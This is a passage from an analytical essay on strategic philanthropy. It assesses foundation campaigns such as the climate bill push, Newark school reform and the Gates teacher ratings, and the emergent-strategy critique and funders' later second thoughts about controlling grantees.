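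Skocpol's comparison is persuasive about what the climate campaign lacked, but less so about whether a popular network would have saved the bill. Health reform passed with Democratic votes alone, and Health Care for America Now worked mainly on Democrats. The climate bill was always going to lose Democrats from coal and oil states, so it needed Republicans, and Republican senators feared primary challengers from their right. Unions and community groups had little influence over Republican primary voters. Skocpol herself wrote that nothing about the climate reformers' approach looked irrational when Barack Obama took office.

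*Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013), by the Carbon Tax Center, which campaigns for a carbon tax, blamed cap and trade itself for concealing what it would cost. Skocpol partly agreed, and preferred a scheme that would return most of the revenue to households as a visible yearly check. According to Nisbet, other critics thought the funders had relied too much on renewable energy and carbon pricing, and argued that support for nuclear power or for capturing carbon from power plants might have attracted some conservatives.

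Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund blamed poor execution, arguing that a football team can lose with a good game plan. Joe Romm, a blogger at the Center for American Progress, insisted that the bill could have passed the Senate with 51 votes if Obama had forced through a rule requiring only a majority. Skocpol replied in *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule that out. There is better evidence that the campaign made smaller mistakes. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* calls the failure to fight back in the summer of 2009 fateful, and Bartosiewicz and Miley agree that the groups began their Senate campaign too late. But in a passage that Brest quotes, the advocacy specialists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt credit the campaign with using "every trick in the book".

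The argument that the funders were unlucky rests on the recession and how quickly politics changed. In 2008, according to Jaffe (2018), leading Republicans and Democrats still agreed on the implications of climate research, and the Republican candidate for president had sponsored climate bills. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) warns against learning too much from any one defeat, because most bills fail in the American system. But it also reports that the gap between Democratic and Republican voters over the threat of climate change was already about 25 percentage points in 2001 and had doubled by 2010. The funders could have seen that gap growing, even though they couldn't have predicted the Tea Party.

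The most likely answer is that the theory was reasonable in 2007 but wrong by 2009. It predicted fairly clearly that business support would bring Republican votes, but in the Senate it brought none. Harvey's energy fund had changed course when its plan stalled after the 2000 election, but this time the funders and their grantees had committed to one coalition and one policy, and they had few alternatives.

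Hewlett and Packard commissioned an unusually frank case study of the first years of ClimateWorks. It found that the organisation had measurably cut emissions but had no clear structure, listened poorly to criticism and failed to attract other funders. Gayle Peterson, who wrote the study, told Inside Philanthropy that ClimateWorks was "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". Under a new chief executive from 2012, ClimateWorks changed from directing other funders to bringing them together and filling gaps in their work.

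Other funders also changed direction. Nisbet examined 2,502 grants that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015 and found more money going to state and city policies, low-income and minority communities, and efforts to mobilise the public. Nearly a quarter of the money still went to renewable energy and efficiency, and comparatively little went to other low-carbon technologies.

### Wilsdon's shock and Brest's reply

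In June 2014 Brest sat on a conference panel with James Wilsdon, a professor at the University of Sussex who studied science and democracy. By Brest's account, Wilsdon criticised Hewlett and other foundations for supporting the failed efforts in Congress and at Copenhagen. Brest answered that he had thought the chance of success very low. Wilsdon thought this made the decision worse, and found it "pretty shocking" to spend half a billion dollars on a 5 to 10 percent chance at best.

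Brest gave Wilsdon the same answer he gave Collins, that a large enough benefit justifies long odds. He conceded that nobody could quantify the benefits of climate policy, but he considered them potentially huge by any standard. He wrote that this prospect gave foundation staff and boards "the courage to fail".

Hewlett probably spent less than half a billion dollars on the two efforts. Brest doesn't explain that figure, but it matches Hewlett's whole pledge to ClimateWorks, which also paid for work such as cleaner cement factories in China. According to Bartosiewicz and Miley, ClimateWorks made $213 million in grants in 2009 and 2010. A little over a quarter of that went to its main American partner, the Energy Foundation, which didn't work only on cap and trade. ClimateWorks also funded some American groups directly, and other donors spent heavily on the bill, so the whole campaign may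 well have cost hundreds of millions.

Brest is right about the principle even at the cost Wilsdon gives. If $500 million buys a 5 percent chance of success, the attempt breaks even when success is worth $10 billion. The 2007 plan put American emissions at about 25 tons per person a year, or roughly 7.5 billion tons for the country. If avoiding a ton is worth $20, a law that cut those emissions by a tenth would be worth $15 billion a year. The foundations would deserve only part of the credit, but the benefit is large enough that part of it would still justify the spending.

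However, the grants should be judged by how much they raised the bill's chance of passing. If the bill would have had a 4 percent chance without the foundations and had 5 percent with them, their $500 million added one percentage point, and success would have to be worth $50 billion to justify the grants. The principle also can't show that this was the right campaign to fund. It could equally have justified the kind of popular movement that Skocpol wanted, which would have been twice as good a bet if it had a 10 percent chance for the same money.

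Long odds also make a funder's judgment very hard to check, as the example of twenty failed campaigns showed. At the odds Wilsdon quoted, ten independent bets would all fail about 60 percent of the time if each had a 5 percent chance of success, and about 35 percent of the time if each had a 10 percent chance. The defeat of a single climate bill is therefore almost no evidence about whether the funders judged its chances correctly.

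The two bets that Wilsdon criticised were not independent. Supporters of the American bill hoped that signing it into law would strengthen the country's negotiating position at Copenhagen, and the same opposition in Congress weakened both efforts. When one political change can cause several grants to fail, making more grants protects a funder much less than it would if their outcomes were independent.

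The evidence of what odds the funders gave before the vote is mixed. The 2007 plan assumed that the United States would eventually adopt a carbon price, although the sponsoring foundations did not necessarily share the consultants' views. In 2009 Susan Bell, a Hewlett vice president, was more cautious, telling Alliance magazine before the Copenhagen conference that, with health care competing for attention, it remained to be seen how much political capital the White House would spend on climate. Neither source includes a percentage. Brest may well have believed all along that the odds were long, but he first gave a figure in public after the defeat, so it is weak evidence of what the funders expected. If they had privately thought success more likely than not, the defeat should have changed their minds much more than if they had thought it unlikely.

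A foundation that makes such bets can still test and correct its judgment. It can write down its odds in advance and predict intermediate steps, such as how many Republican senators will support a bill by a certain date. Those predictions can prove wrong long before the campaign fails, and the foundation can identify why.

### Newark

Schools should be a fairer test, because students take exams every year and researchers can compare their results with those of similar students elsewhere. In 2010 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, gave $100 million to transform the public schools of Newark, New Jersey, where nearly half of students dropped out of high school, and other donors matched the gift. Zuckerberg worked with the state's governor and the city's mayor, and backed a plan that relied partly on expanding charter schools, which receive public money but operate outside the usual school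 bureaucracy.

In an article republished by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, Katherine Fulton, a long-time adviser to funders, used Newark as her example of a strategy made by donors. Drawing on the journalist Dale Russakoff's book *The Prize*, she wrote that the reformers thought they already knew the answer and saw no need to listen to teachers or residents. She called the results after five years deeply disappointing.

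Later research by the Harvard economist Thomas Kane and colleagues was more favorable. They compared the progress of Newark's pupils with that of similar pupils elsewhere in New Jersey. Progress fell at first, perhaps because the reforms were disruptive, and then recovered. By the fifth year it had improved significantly in English and had not changed significantly in mathematics. About 62 percent of the gain in English came from pupils moving to more effective schools, both charter and district, as weaker ones closed. The gain was modest for $200 million, but it suggests that part of the donors' theory was right. It doesn't resolve Fulton's complaint about how the donors treated the city, since residents who had no say in the plan also had to live through the closures and the early decline.

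### Rating teachers

The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation made a larger investment in teachers. From the 2009–10 school year, its Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching programme worked with three school districts, in Memphis, Pittsburgh and Hillsborough County, Florida, and with four charter school networks in California. It cost about $575 million up to 2016. The foundation paid about $212 million of this, and the districts, charter networks and other funders paid the rest.

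As the first step in the theory of change, each district or network rated its teachers by combining classroom observations with their pupils' progress in tests. It was then to use the ratings to decide whom to hire, keep or dismiss, to choose training for teachers who needed it, and to offer the best ones higher pay or more senior roles. These steps were meant to improve teaching, especially for low-income pupils from ethnic minorities, so that more of them would do well in school and go on to college.

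The RAND Corporation evaluated the programme with the American Institutes for Research. Their final report, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (2018), compared results with those of similar schools outside the programme. The districts and networks had built the rating systems and carried out many of the other measures, but by 2015 their pupils were not doing dramatically better than pupils elsewhere. The researchers found no evidence that low-income minority pupils had gained better access to effective teachers, or that effective teachers had become more likely to stay. In most places ineffective teachers did become more likely to leave, one of the few intended changes to appear.

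This is much stronger evidence than the defeat of the climate bill. The foundation had promised a large, measurable improvement in results at seven sites over several years, and the improvement did not appear. Bad luck is a poor explanation for disappointing results across so many sites.

Even so, RAND could not tell exactly what had gone wrong. The theory might have been mistaken, since knowing which teachers are weak doesn't by itself make them better. Schools also gave very few teachers low ratings and dismissed few of them, so they never fully tried the tougher part of the plan. The programme may also have needed more time. Many other American school districts adopted similar rating systems during the same years, partly because the federal government encouraged them to. If the comparison schools were using much the same policy, the evaluation could have missed some of its benefits, though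 the foundation had hoped for gains large enough to stand out anyway.

In a speech in October 2017, before the final report came out, Bill Gates announced that the foundation would no longer invest directly in new initiatives based on teacher evaluations and ratings. It expected to spend $1.7 billion on American schools over the next five years, about 60 percent of it on new curricula and on networks of schools that would identify their own problems and choose their own solutions. The foundation still set the networks' goal, which was to get more students, particularly poor and minority students, through high school and into college, but it gave schools much more choice in how to pursue it.

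## The complexity critique and emergent strategy, 2011 to 2015

Well before Gates gave schools more choice over means, people who advised and evaluated foundations had concluded that many strategic plans did little good. Some blamed how foundations carried out the method, while others decided the method itself was wrong for the hardest problems.

### Plans on paper

The first complaint came in *Beyond the Veneer of Strategic Philanthropy* (Patrizi and Heid Thompson, 2010), which found that foundations usually wrote a strategy, made the grants and moved on to the next strategy. Patricia Patrizi directed the Evaluation Roundtable, a network of foundation staff interested in evaluation. In 2008 she and Elizabeth Heid Thompson interviewed senior people at foundations and brought together staff from 28 foundations, including Gates, Packard and Rockefeller, for three days. One staff member told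 them, "For us, strategy is a piece of paper." One executive asked his program officers how much they had invested in each strategy, and they didn't know. When his foundation labelled its grants by strategy, 55 percent didn't fit any strategy.

Grantees had little part in the planning. Foundations typically consulted them either so early that the discussion stayed general or so late that they could only agree. Program officers were under pressure to make the next grant and seldom had time to find out how the last ones were going. The targets were also often guesses, because a foundation starting a new strategy has no past results to analyse, as a company does when it sets performance measures for a process it has run many times.

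The evidence comes from interviews and the authors' own consulting work, and the 55 percent figure covers a single foundation. Patrizi and Heid Thompson thought foundations had carried out strategic philanthropy too partially and too weakly for anyone to judge whether it worked. Brest quoted their findings at length and took them as a reason to improve the practice. His defence is fair up to a point, but if well-staffed foundations with expensive consultants still struggled after a decade, the difficulty is itself a weakness of the approach.

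### Simple, complicated and complex problems

The second complaint came from people who had sold the method. Mark Kramer, who wrote *Philanthropy's New Agenda* with Porter in 1999, was by then a managing director of the consulting firm FSG. In *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World*, Kania, Kramer and Russell (2014) wrote that they had helped hundreds of funders and nonprofits adopt clear goals, data-driven strategies and rigorous evaluation, but that the results had often disappointed them.

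Their explanation starts with a distinction between simple, complicated and complex problems, which they took from the complexity theorist David Snowden. A simple problem, such as building a hospital, may be hard work, but it has a known solution, and experienced people can predict fairly well what it will cost and how long it will take. A complicated problem, such as developing a vaccine, may take many failed attempts, but researchers learn from each one, and a successful formula keeps working. A complex problem, such as improving the health of a population, has many causes that affect one another and keep changing. Health depends on wages, diet, family life and social norms as well as medical care, and a programme that succeeds in one town may fail in the next.

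Kania and colleagues thought the usual tools worked for simple and complicated problems, which receive most philanthropic money. They believed they had been wrong to use the same tools on complex problems.

The logic model for the Northside Neighborhood Center's vaccination plan multiplied a series of percentages, which makes sense if each rate stays about the same whatever happens at the other steps. Suppose instead that a foundation hopes to pass a law by persuading forty companies to support it, expecting the companies to win over legislators. The first ten companies win over several. Their success alarms a rival industry, which starts its own campaign, and the next thirty companies win over nobody. No single percentage describes the step from company support to legislators' support, and a rate measured in the first year would mislead the foundation in the third.

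Kania and colleagues add that a fixed plan commits a funder to the same agenda for years while the chance of success rises and falls. They also think it is a mistake to expect a proven programme to spread by copying, because each place has its own history, leaders and resources.

Kania and colleagues applied their categories to schools. Giving more money to a poor school is simple, improving its teachers is complicated, and raising achievement across a whole school system is complex. They wrote this while the Gates Foundation's teacher programme was still running, and the programme's disappointing results for pupils later fitted the categories fairly well. The same case shows how hard the categories are to apply in advance. The foundation wanted better teachers in order to improve pupils' results, so its theory of change combined a complicated problem with a complex one. Kania and colleagues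 admit that foundations have rarely distinguished clearly between the two.

They overstate their case when they write that, with complex problems, learning from past efforts "does not necessarily contribute to better future results". If past experience were no help, the constant learning they recommend would be pointless. It is more defensible to say that experience is a poorer guide to complex problems than to simple ones, but that is a difference of degree.

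### Strategy that changes along the way

For an alternative, Kania and colleagues turned to Henry Mintzberg, a management professor at McGill University, who compared the strategy an organisation intends with the one it realises. Suppose the foundation behind the Alder River Trust intends to fund a training course for farmers and research into stricter fertiliser limits. The course goes ahead, and Mintzberg calls that part of the plan deliberate. A new government has no interest in stricter limits, so the research does not go ahead and that part is unrealised. Then a supermarket chain asks for help finding farms with low runoff, and the foundation agrees. This work is emergent because nobody planned it. The realised strategy consists of the course and the supermarket work.

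Mintzberg's diagram describes what happens to almost any organisation. Harvey's energy fund had an emergent strategy in this sense when it gave up on companies and turned to the states. Kania and colleagues go further and tell foundations to expect such changes and organise for them. They say the board should still set goals and budgets but stop expecting staff to follow a detailed plan for several years. They also want staff to spend time watching the whole field, including organisations they don't fund. John Cawley of the J. W. McConnell Family Foundation in Canada compared this approach to travelling with a compass instead of a map, since a map depends on somebody having crossed the ground before.

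Some of the advice uses the language of complexity science, but the ideas are fairly simple. *Co-creation* means that a foundation makes and revises its strategy with the other organisations that affect the problem, because it cannot force governments, companies and charities to follow its own plan.

An *attractor* is a person, idea or event that is already drawing people towards the funder's goal or away from it. The funder can't reliably predict attractors, but it can notice them and strengthen or weaken their effect. McConnell, for example, had supported a network of more than 30 Canadian sports organisations. When the government decided to increase spending to counter the 2008 downturn, the network was ready to ask for sports facilities in deprived areas. By the network's own estimate, some $3 billion went into building or renovating them as a result.

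*System fitness* is the ability of all the organisations in a field to adapt, which depends on what they know and how well they work together. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $6 million a year to C40, a network of mayors concerned about climate change. C40's staff helped cities share what had worked. Kania and colleagues report that its 63 cities had taken 4,734 actions and were on track to cut annual emissions by 1.3 billion tons by 2030. However, mayors who join a climate network probably care about the climate already, and the total does not exclude what they would have done anyway.

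The evidence that relationships matter is somewhat better. Anthony Bryk and colleagues studied 400 elementary schools in Chicago and measured trust among teachers, parents, pupils and principals. Schools where trust was improving recorded learning gains of 8 percent in reading and 20 percent in mathematics over five years. Trust distinguished improving schools from others better than curriculum or teaching methods did. People may also trust each other more because their school is improving, so the figures don't show how much a funder could achieve by building trust.

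### Rockefeller and impact investing

The article's main example is the Rockefeller Foundation's work on impact investing, which seeks a social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return. In 2007 the foundation invited leaders in the field to its conference centre at Bellagio, where they coined the term. A second meeting, in 2008, produced a common framework, and Rockefeller began a five-year, $42 million initiative. Its staff spent much more time working with allied organisations than making grants.

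The initiative changed considerably. In the first two years, 70 percent of the money went to intermediaries such as the Acumen Fund, which place investors' money in businesses and projects. In the last three, 75 percent went to research, advocacy and ways for investors to work together. Staff had hoped to attract large institutional investors, but turned to rich families, who seemed more willing to experiment. In 2010 staff decided that public policy mattered more than they had thought and formed a policy committee, which Kania and colleagues credit with leading to more than $2 billion of government funding.

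Kania and colleagues say that $6 billion of new capital went into impact investments over four years and that three-quarters of this growth "could be tied directly to Rockefeller's efforts". By that estimate, each dollar from the foundation brought in about $100. They add that Rockefeller did this without an initial formal theory of change or a logic model.

Most of their account comes from an evaluation that Rockefeller commissioned. Jackson and Harji (2012), in *Unlocking Capital, Activating a Movement*, called the initiative very successful after interviewing more than 100 people in 11 countries. But the evaluation's evidence supports a smaller claim. The figure of nearly $6 billion covers new funds and deals across the whole field, which was "small but rapidly growing" before the initiative started. The word "decisive", which Kania and colleagues quote, reflects the view of leaders in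 the field, some of them Rockefeller grantees and partners. They were describing the foundation's part in building understanding of impact investing and support for it.

Linking money to Rockefeller's efforts also doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Three-quarters of $6 billion is $4.5 billion, or $107 for each of the foundation's dollars. If investors would have put four-fifths of that into similar projects anyway, the ratio falls to about $21 per dollar. That would still be impressive, but it would measure money invested, and the initiative aimed to improve poor people's lives. Jackson and Harji found that smaller funds could show social benefits, mostly through qualitative evidence.

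The case is also not a clean example of working without a plan. Rockefeller's board approved the money to fix the field's lack of intermediaries and leadership. Jackson and Harji set out a theory of change for the initiative, which may not have been formally written down at the start, and thought the results clearly validated its basic elements. They also praised the team's discipline in keeping to four intended outcomes.

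The two accounts disagree most about public policy. Kania and colleagues see the 2010 move into policy as an example of staff sensing an opportunity that nobody could have anticipated. Jackson and Harji list it among the things that did not work, because it came too late. They point out that governments had been central to microfinance and community development finance, and that the foundation could have learned from that history. Rockefeller might have done better in this case by planning more than by trying harder to sense opportunities as they arose.

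The case is good evidence that a foundation can help build a field by bringing people together and moving money as it learns, but it gives little support to the claim that such a foundation should do without a theory of change.

### Whether the critique was fair, and whether it was new

Peter Frumkin of the University of Pennsylvania replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that Kania and colleagues had attacked a straw man, a funder who pursues a goal without adjusting along the way. He was right about the theory of strategic philanthropy, since Brest's definition had always included course correction. But Patrizi and Heid Thompson had found that many foundations did behave like the straw man. Darren Walker, the new president of the Ford Foundation, recalled that when he worked for a community development group in Harlem, he and his colleagues "sometimes felt imprisoned by logic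 frameworks" and the slides that funders required.

Others doubted that emergent strategy was a real alternative. Mark Speich, head of the Vodafone Foundation in Germany, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it amounted to adaptive tactics and sound judgment, the daily work of any responsible foundation manager. Kenneth Prewitt, a former senior vice president at the Rockefeller Foundation, called it common sense and regretted that anyone had needed to write it down. He pointed out that nearly a century earlier, a Rockefeller fund had set out to strengthen American social science with research grants. It found that the country also needed doctoral training, so it added that, and then added new institutions as further gaps appeared.

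Kania and colleagues cheerfully accepted the criticism that emergent strategy was common sense and that it relied on jargon. They replied that many foundations' procedures still prevented staff from acting on that common sense. This is a good reply, though it makes emergent strategy more of a management reform than a new theory.

Frumkin raised a harder objection, that a funder has to draw a boundary around a problem before it can act, and much of what decides the outcome will lie outside that boundary. A foundation that improves teaching may find that parents' involvement matters more, and that this depends on their working hours. Philanthropy doesn't have enough money to follow every cause. Prewitt made a similar point with an imaginary earthquake in San Francisco. A funder could send food and tents, improve the city's disaster planning, campaign for stronger buildings or pay for research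 into predicting earthquakes. He thought any of these was a reasonable choice, provided the funder was clear about it and did not suddenly move the research money into food. Kania and colleagues replied that Frumkin's attention to outside factors sounded much like their own attention to attractors. But an emergent funder can't afford to work on every cause it notices, so it still has to decide which ones to ignore.

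The exchange undermined the distinction between simple and complex problems. Christine Letts of Harvard pointed out that even known solutions can fail in a new place. The lender ACCION had spent years perfecting small loans, but could not explain why they were failing in Brooklyn. Brest placed all problems on a continuum and argued that funders have to make predictions at every point on it. Someone lobbying for a bill picks a senator they expect to listen and to influence others, and Rockefeller had to predict what each organisation in its network could contribute. Brest also worried that reserving adaptation for "complex" problems would give funders an excuse not to adapt elsewhere. Kania and colleagues conceded that the categories were not sharply separate. Given that concession, a funder can no longer choose its method by classifying the problem. It has to judge how far ahead it can make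 useful predictions, and plan in detail only that far.

### Who answers for the result

An emergent funder can explain away almost any failure by saying that circumstances changed. Zia Khan, a Rockefeller vice president who otherwise liked the article, asked how to tell whether a missed goal was a natural result of complexity or was due to poor implementation. Kania and colleagues called this a central challenge but did not resolve it.

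Khan suggested making specific predictions and being willing to abandon them. He described Rockefeller's campaign against hookworm in the American South, which began in 1909 with a clear goal and a plan to survey the disease, treat people at mobile clinics and educate the public. When southerners took offence, staff invented new kinds of outreach, including some of the first public service films. They could compare events with their original plan. Khan quotes the saying, "You learn more by being specifically wrong than by being vaguely right." His approach seems the best answer available, because it requires a specific prediction but lets people change course.

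In Nonprofit Quarterly, Schambra agreed with much of the critique but doubted that foundations would act on it. He argued that board members from business liked targets and quarterly figures, and that an emergent strategy would sound to them like staff making things up as they went along. Experience in foreign aid supports his doubt. Jodi Nelson noted that critics had long made the same case against the logical framework, a planning chart that Western aid agencies adopted in the 1990s, and it was still the standard tool.

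Schambra also asked what the change would do for a small charity. Kania and colleagues no longer expected funders to follow a logic model for complex problems, but kept the old method for simple and complicated ones. A neighbourhood group could therefore still have to fill in the same forms, even though its funder no longer required them of itself. Brest thought that each organisation within a complex strategy needed a "simple and somewhat rigid" plan of its own.

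Walker wanted to change that relationship. He insisted that foundations should care about outcomes such as economic equality, but he thought grantees should choose how to pursue them, with foundations as the "supporting cast". Co-creation gives grantees a say in that choice, which is less than Walker wanted.

In *Designing for Emergence*, Darling, Sparkes Guber and colleagues (2019) studied seven initiatives and concluded that unplanned solutions tended to appear when leaders kept a clear goal but let local groups choose and test their own ways of reaching it. They then described how the small McCune Charitable Foundation in New Mexico stopped fitting grantees into its nine programme areas and joined other funders in offering unrestricted grants to groups of nonprofits that formed their own partnerships. The affordable-housing proposals impressed the funders so much that they paid for three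 planning grants instead of one. The case shows that a foundation can let grantees choose their own methods, but it is weak evidence about results, because McCune's director co-wrote the paper and planning grants don't show whether any housing was built.

### Taming a problem by stages

Brest made a larger concession in his 2015 essay, accepting that some problems are "wicked", meaning that nobody can define or solve them definitively. His examples were cybersecurity, political polarisation and the early stages of social movements. A funder facing such a problem may have to try several approaches and see what works, or support leaders it has confidence in. Hewlett's cybersecurity programme, for example, set out to build a field of expertise without promoting any particular policy. Brest expected such work to clarify the problem until clear goals, evidence-based strategies and monitoring became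 possible.

His best example is the American civil rights movement. After the Second World War its organisations disagreed about whether to seek integration or self-determination, and equal treatment or equal results. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund nevertheless developed a precise strategy against segregated education. It brought cases about graduate and professional schools first, so that the Supreme Court would be comfortable with the principle before ruling on children's schools, as it did in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. This strategy required the Fund to turn down demands for immediate action.

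This is a persuasive example of careful planning within a very complex struggle. But Brest chose as his example a strategy that worked, and a funder starting out can't know which wicked problems will become manageable. He also acknowledges that the early stages may require relaxing or postponing strategic philanthropy's requirements. A foundation that backs trusted leaders before anyone has settled the goal is doing roughly what critics of strategic philanthropy recommended.

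By 2015 the two sides were close. Kramer wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he could hardly imagine anyone objecting to Brest's basic framework. He thought the real disagreement was over what people meant by a goal and a strategy. He published a much harsher article some years later.

### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

Brest took much of his view of advocacy from Teles and Schmitt's *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), a paper Hewlett helped publish. Teles and Schmitt argued that funders should put less effort into evaluating particular campaigns and more into evaluating the people who run them.

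Teles and Schmitt reasoned that politics changes quickly and opponents respond. A campaign that seems to be failing may suddenly succeed, or a promising one collapse, and a tactic that won one fight may be useless in the next once opponents have seen it. A good logic model is therefore poor evidence that an advocacy group will succeed. They looked instead for *strategic capacity*, the ability to read political change, understand the opposition and adapt.

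The health reformers show why the timing of an evaluation matters. An evaluator who judged them in 1995 would have recorded an expensive defeat. Over the following years, advocates worked out a detailed policy, talked with small-business groups that might have blocked it, and set aside tens of millions of dollars for grassroots work aimed at important legislators. The law passed in 2010. The climate campaign was also large and skilled, but it lost, so neither effort nor a single result is a reliable measure of an advocate.

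A longer record is more informative. If one group wins 20 percent of its fights and another wins 10 percent, the better group has about a 57 percent chance of winning at least six out of thirty, and the weaker one has about a 7 percent chance. Real records are harder to interpret, because groups share the credit for victories and can improve their figures by picking easy fights. A funder would also have to look at how a group behaved, such as whether it anticipated trouble and how it responded.

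Teles and Schmitt accept that this takes judgment. They call evaluating advocacy a craft, closer to a trained skill than to a scientific method. Peter Levine, in *how to evaluate advocacy*, admired the experience behind the paper but noted that it contained little data and few citations. The paper's central claim, that evaluators can recognise strategic capacity before the results are in, is plausible but untested. The danger is that program officers will see this capacity in people they already know and like.

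One group of evaluators wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that their own experience led them to disagree with Teles and Schmitt and to favour more rigorous methods. Their article, *Assessing Advocacy*, offers a framework that rates a proposed campaign on nine conditions, from effective champions to favourable timing, as an aid to expert judgment. A funder could use these conditions to decide whether to support a campaign this year, and a group's strategic capacity to decide whether to support it for the next ten. Unrestricted money also suits the longer commitment, because it leaves the group free to change tactics.

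### Experts and citizens

Schambra also raised an objection that better planning could not meet. He told Hewlett's staff that even the idea of "solving problems" was biased, because it favoured experts' analysis over a community's accumulated wisdom. He said foundations had been looking for the root causes of social problems since the early twentieth century and had not solved any of those problems for good.

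Schambra's deeper concern was self-government. In a passage that Brest quotes, he draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote *Democracy in America*, to argue that people learn to be responsible citizens by running local associations together. Many of these associations are amateurish and duplicate one another's work, but he thought these were minor drawbacks compared with the education they provide. On this view, an outside expert's plan can do harm even if it is right, because residents who follow it lose the practice of making their own.

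In *Bill Schambra's Problem with Evidence-Based Philanthropy*, Brest answered with a parable set in London during the cholera epidemic of 1854. A neighbourhood centre in Soho asks a foundation for face masks because residents believe that bad air causes the disease. The physician John Snow has statistics linking the deaths to the water pump in Broad Street. The foundation refuses to buy the masks and asks the residents to try removing the pump handle for a few weeks, but they won't. In reality, the handle was removed and the epidemic abated. Brest concluded that a funder should listen to local knowledge and check it against evidence. He added that, given what people knew in 1854, the foundation might have been wise to provide the masks as well.

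The parable is a strong reply to the claim that local people know best. It is weaker when applied to social problems in general, because the epidemic had a single physical cause that an outsider could find and remove, and few problems foundations work on have such a cause. It also leaves out self-government.

Brest responded to that in 2015. He doubted that elderly or homeless people were better off with bumbling organisations than with competent ones. He also argued that a donor who values civil society can make it a goal and pursue it strategically, and that most local associations manage without foundation money. The first point is hard to dispute where a charity provides a service that people badly need. The second makes citizens' control over their own affairs one more goal that a donor may adopt or ignore, and Schambra objected to donors having that choice.

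Pablo Eisenberg, writing in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, thought the debate had missed the real issue, which was that donors were taking control from nonprofits and shutting out those with good new ideas. The choice between Brest and Schambra is harder than either of them made it sound. Brest's foundation could have shown Snow's map to the people of Soho and let them decide what to do about the pump, with the same money on offer either way, but some of them might have died if they decided wrongly.

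## Strategic funders and advisers who changed their minds, 2013 to 2024

Schambra had opposed strategic philanthropy all along. Between 2013 and 2024, criticism also came from people who had practised it, sold advice on it or written the standard book about it. Most of them conceded that funders should restrict and supervise their grants less tightly, but few questioned whether the donor should choose the goal.

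### A board member's farewell

The Public Welfare Foundation, an American funder with an endowment of about $450 million, adopted strategic philanthropy in 2007. Its managers thought it suffered from "scatteration", meaning too many projects in too many fields, so it narrowed its work to a few objectives, such as reducing the number of people in prison and advancing workers' rights. Thomas Scanlon, leaving the board after forty years, told his colleagues in a farewell memo that "we went too far". Nonprofit Quarterly published the memo in 2013. Scanlon was speaking for himself, not the foundation.

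Scanlon agreed that the old foundation had spread its money too widely, and he thought the new one had become well known in its chosen fields. But it no longer accepted unsolicited ideas or paid for direct services to poor people, and it had stopped working internationally because it lacked the expertise to judge applicants abroad. He wanted the foundation to keep its focus but spend less on it, and to give responsive grantmaking an equal place.

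Scanlon's evidence is a list of about a dozen early grants that turned out well, from a foundation that had supported more than 4,500 organisations. The foundation helped start the first hospice in the United States, which it had never planned to do. In 1991 it gave the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation its first grant, to provide artificial limbs in Cambodia, and the veterans later co-founded the campaign against landmines that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. A few great successes can justify many forgettable grants, as Brest had argued about long odds. But Scanlon doesn't say what became of the other grantees, so his list can't show that openness worked better than focus.

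### Brest and the sage-grouse

Brest never renounced strategic philanthropy, but in the second half of his 2015 essay he took up the complaint that strategic funders push grantees around, using the example of a donor who wants to save the sage-grouse. The donor might simply be fond of the bird, or might believe that protecting it will protect many other species that share its habitat. In the second case, an environmental group could share the donor's goal of a healthy landscape and still think the bird was the wrong place to start.

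Brest thought nobody could say in general whether a foundation or the group it funds is the better strategist. The group often knows more about the conditions it works in, while a foundation with its own staff may see more of the field. He therefore favoured unrestricted grants by default where the two sides' goals are reasonably well aligned. He thought a funder with good reasons to pay for a specific project should cover its actual overheads instead of imposing an arbitrary cap.

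This was hardly a change of mind, because Brest had proposed much the same presumption in 2003, in *Smart Money* in Stanford Social Innovation Review. An evaluation officer at another foundation had told him that nobody could evaluate an unrestricted grant. Brest answered that the funder in effect adopts the grantee's mission and judges the grant much as the organisation judges itself. He admitted that some of the money would go to work outside the funder's strategy and asked funders to tolerate this "slippage". He also answered the funder who supplies 3 percent of a large group's budget and wonders what difference it makes, pointing out that the group would have no budget if every funder reasoned that way.

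The 2003 presumption favored negotiated general operating support. The 2015 version is looser, but the funder still decides whether its goals are close enough to the grantee's for the presumption to apply. The donor with a theory about the sage-grouse can decide that they aren't and offer a project grant, and the environmental group can't appeal that decision to anyone.

### Harvey's regret

Harvey, Brest's co-author, used stronger language in 2016, when he wrote in the Chronicle of Philanthropy that he regretted having promoted strategic philanthropy. The next day Nonprofit Quarterly called his article "half-stepped". It said his examples of disappointing results were accurate, but complained that he attributed the results to "good intentions, badly applied" and always blamed other people for applying them badly.

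Harvey had warned grantmakers that if they confused strategy with "program omniscience" or "suffocating process", they would kill what they were "trying to create". *Nonprofit Quarterly* objected that this wording still treated the grantmaker as the creator. It suggested apologies it considered better, including one for having no respect for self-determination.

"Half-apology" is a fair description. Harvey gave up the heavy procedures and the funder's confidence that it knew best about details, but he still thought donors should make strategy. It is less clear whether he should have apologized for that too. If a sound method failed because people applied it badly, he was right to regret only the application. *Nonprofit Quarterly* believed that donors who plan from a position of power wrong the people they fund, whatever the results. Because that objection is about who decides, evidence of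 good results could not refute it.

### Fifty projects at Clasp

In July 2018 Brest and Harvey published a second edition of *Money Well Spent*, which still argued strongly for strategic philanthropy. Soon afterwards, in *Grants Can Create Dysfunction at Charities. Here's a Solution*, they asked whose strategy should win when a donor and a nonprofit each have one.

Brest and Harvey's example was Clasp, a nonprofit that helps countries write energy-efficiency standards for refrigerators, air conditioners and other appliances. Left to itself, Clasp would work on the products that use the most energy, in the largest countries whose governments wanted its help. But one foundation would pay for work in a particular country, another for a particular product, and another for work on a special timetable, so Clasp ended up with about 50 separate projects. They still credit it with avoiding hundreds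 of millions of tons of carbon, though its chief executive could see important opportunities it missed because of funders' restrictions.

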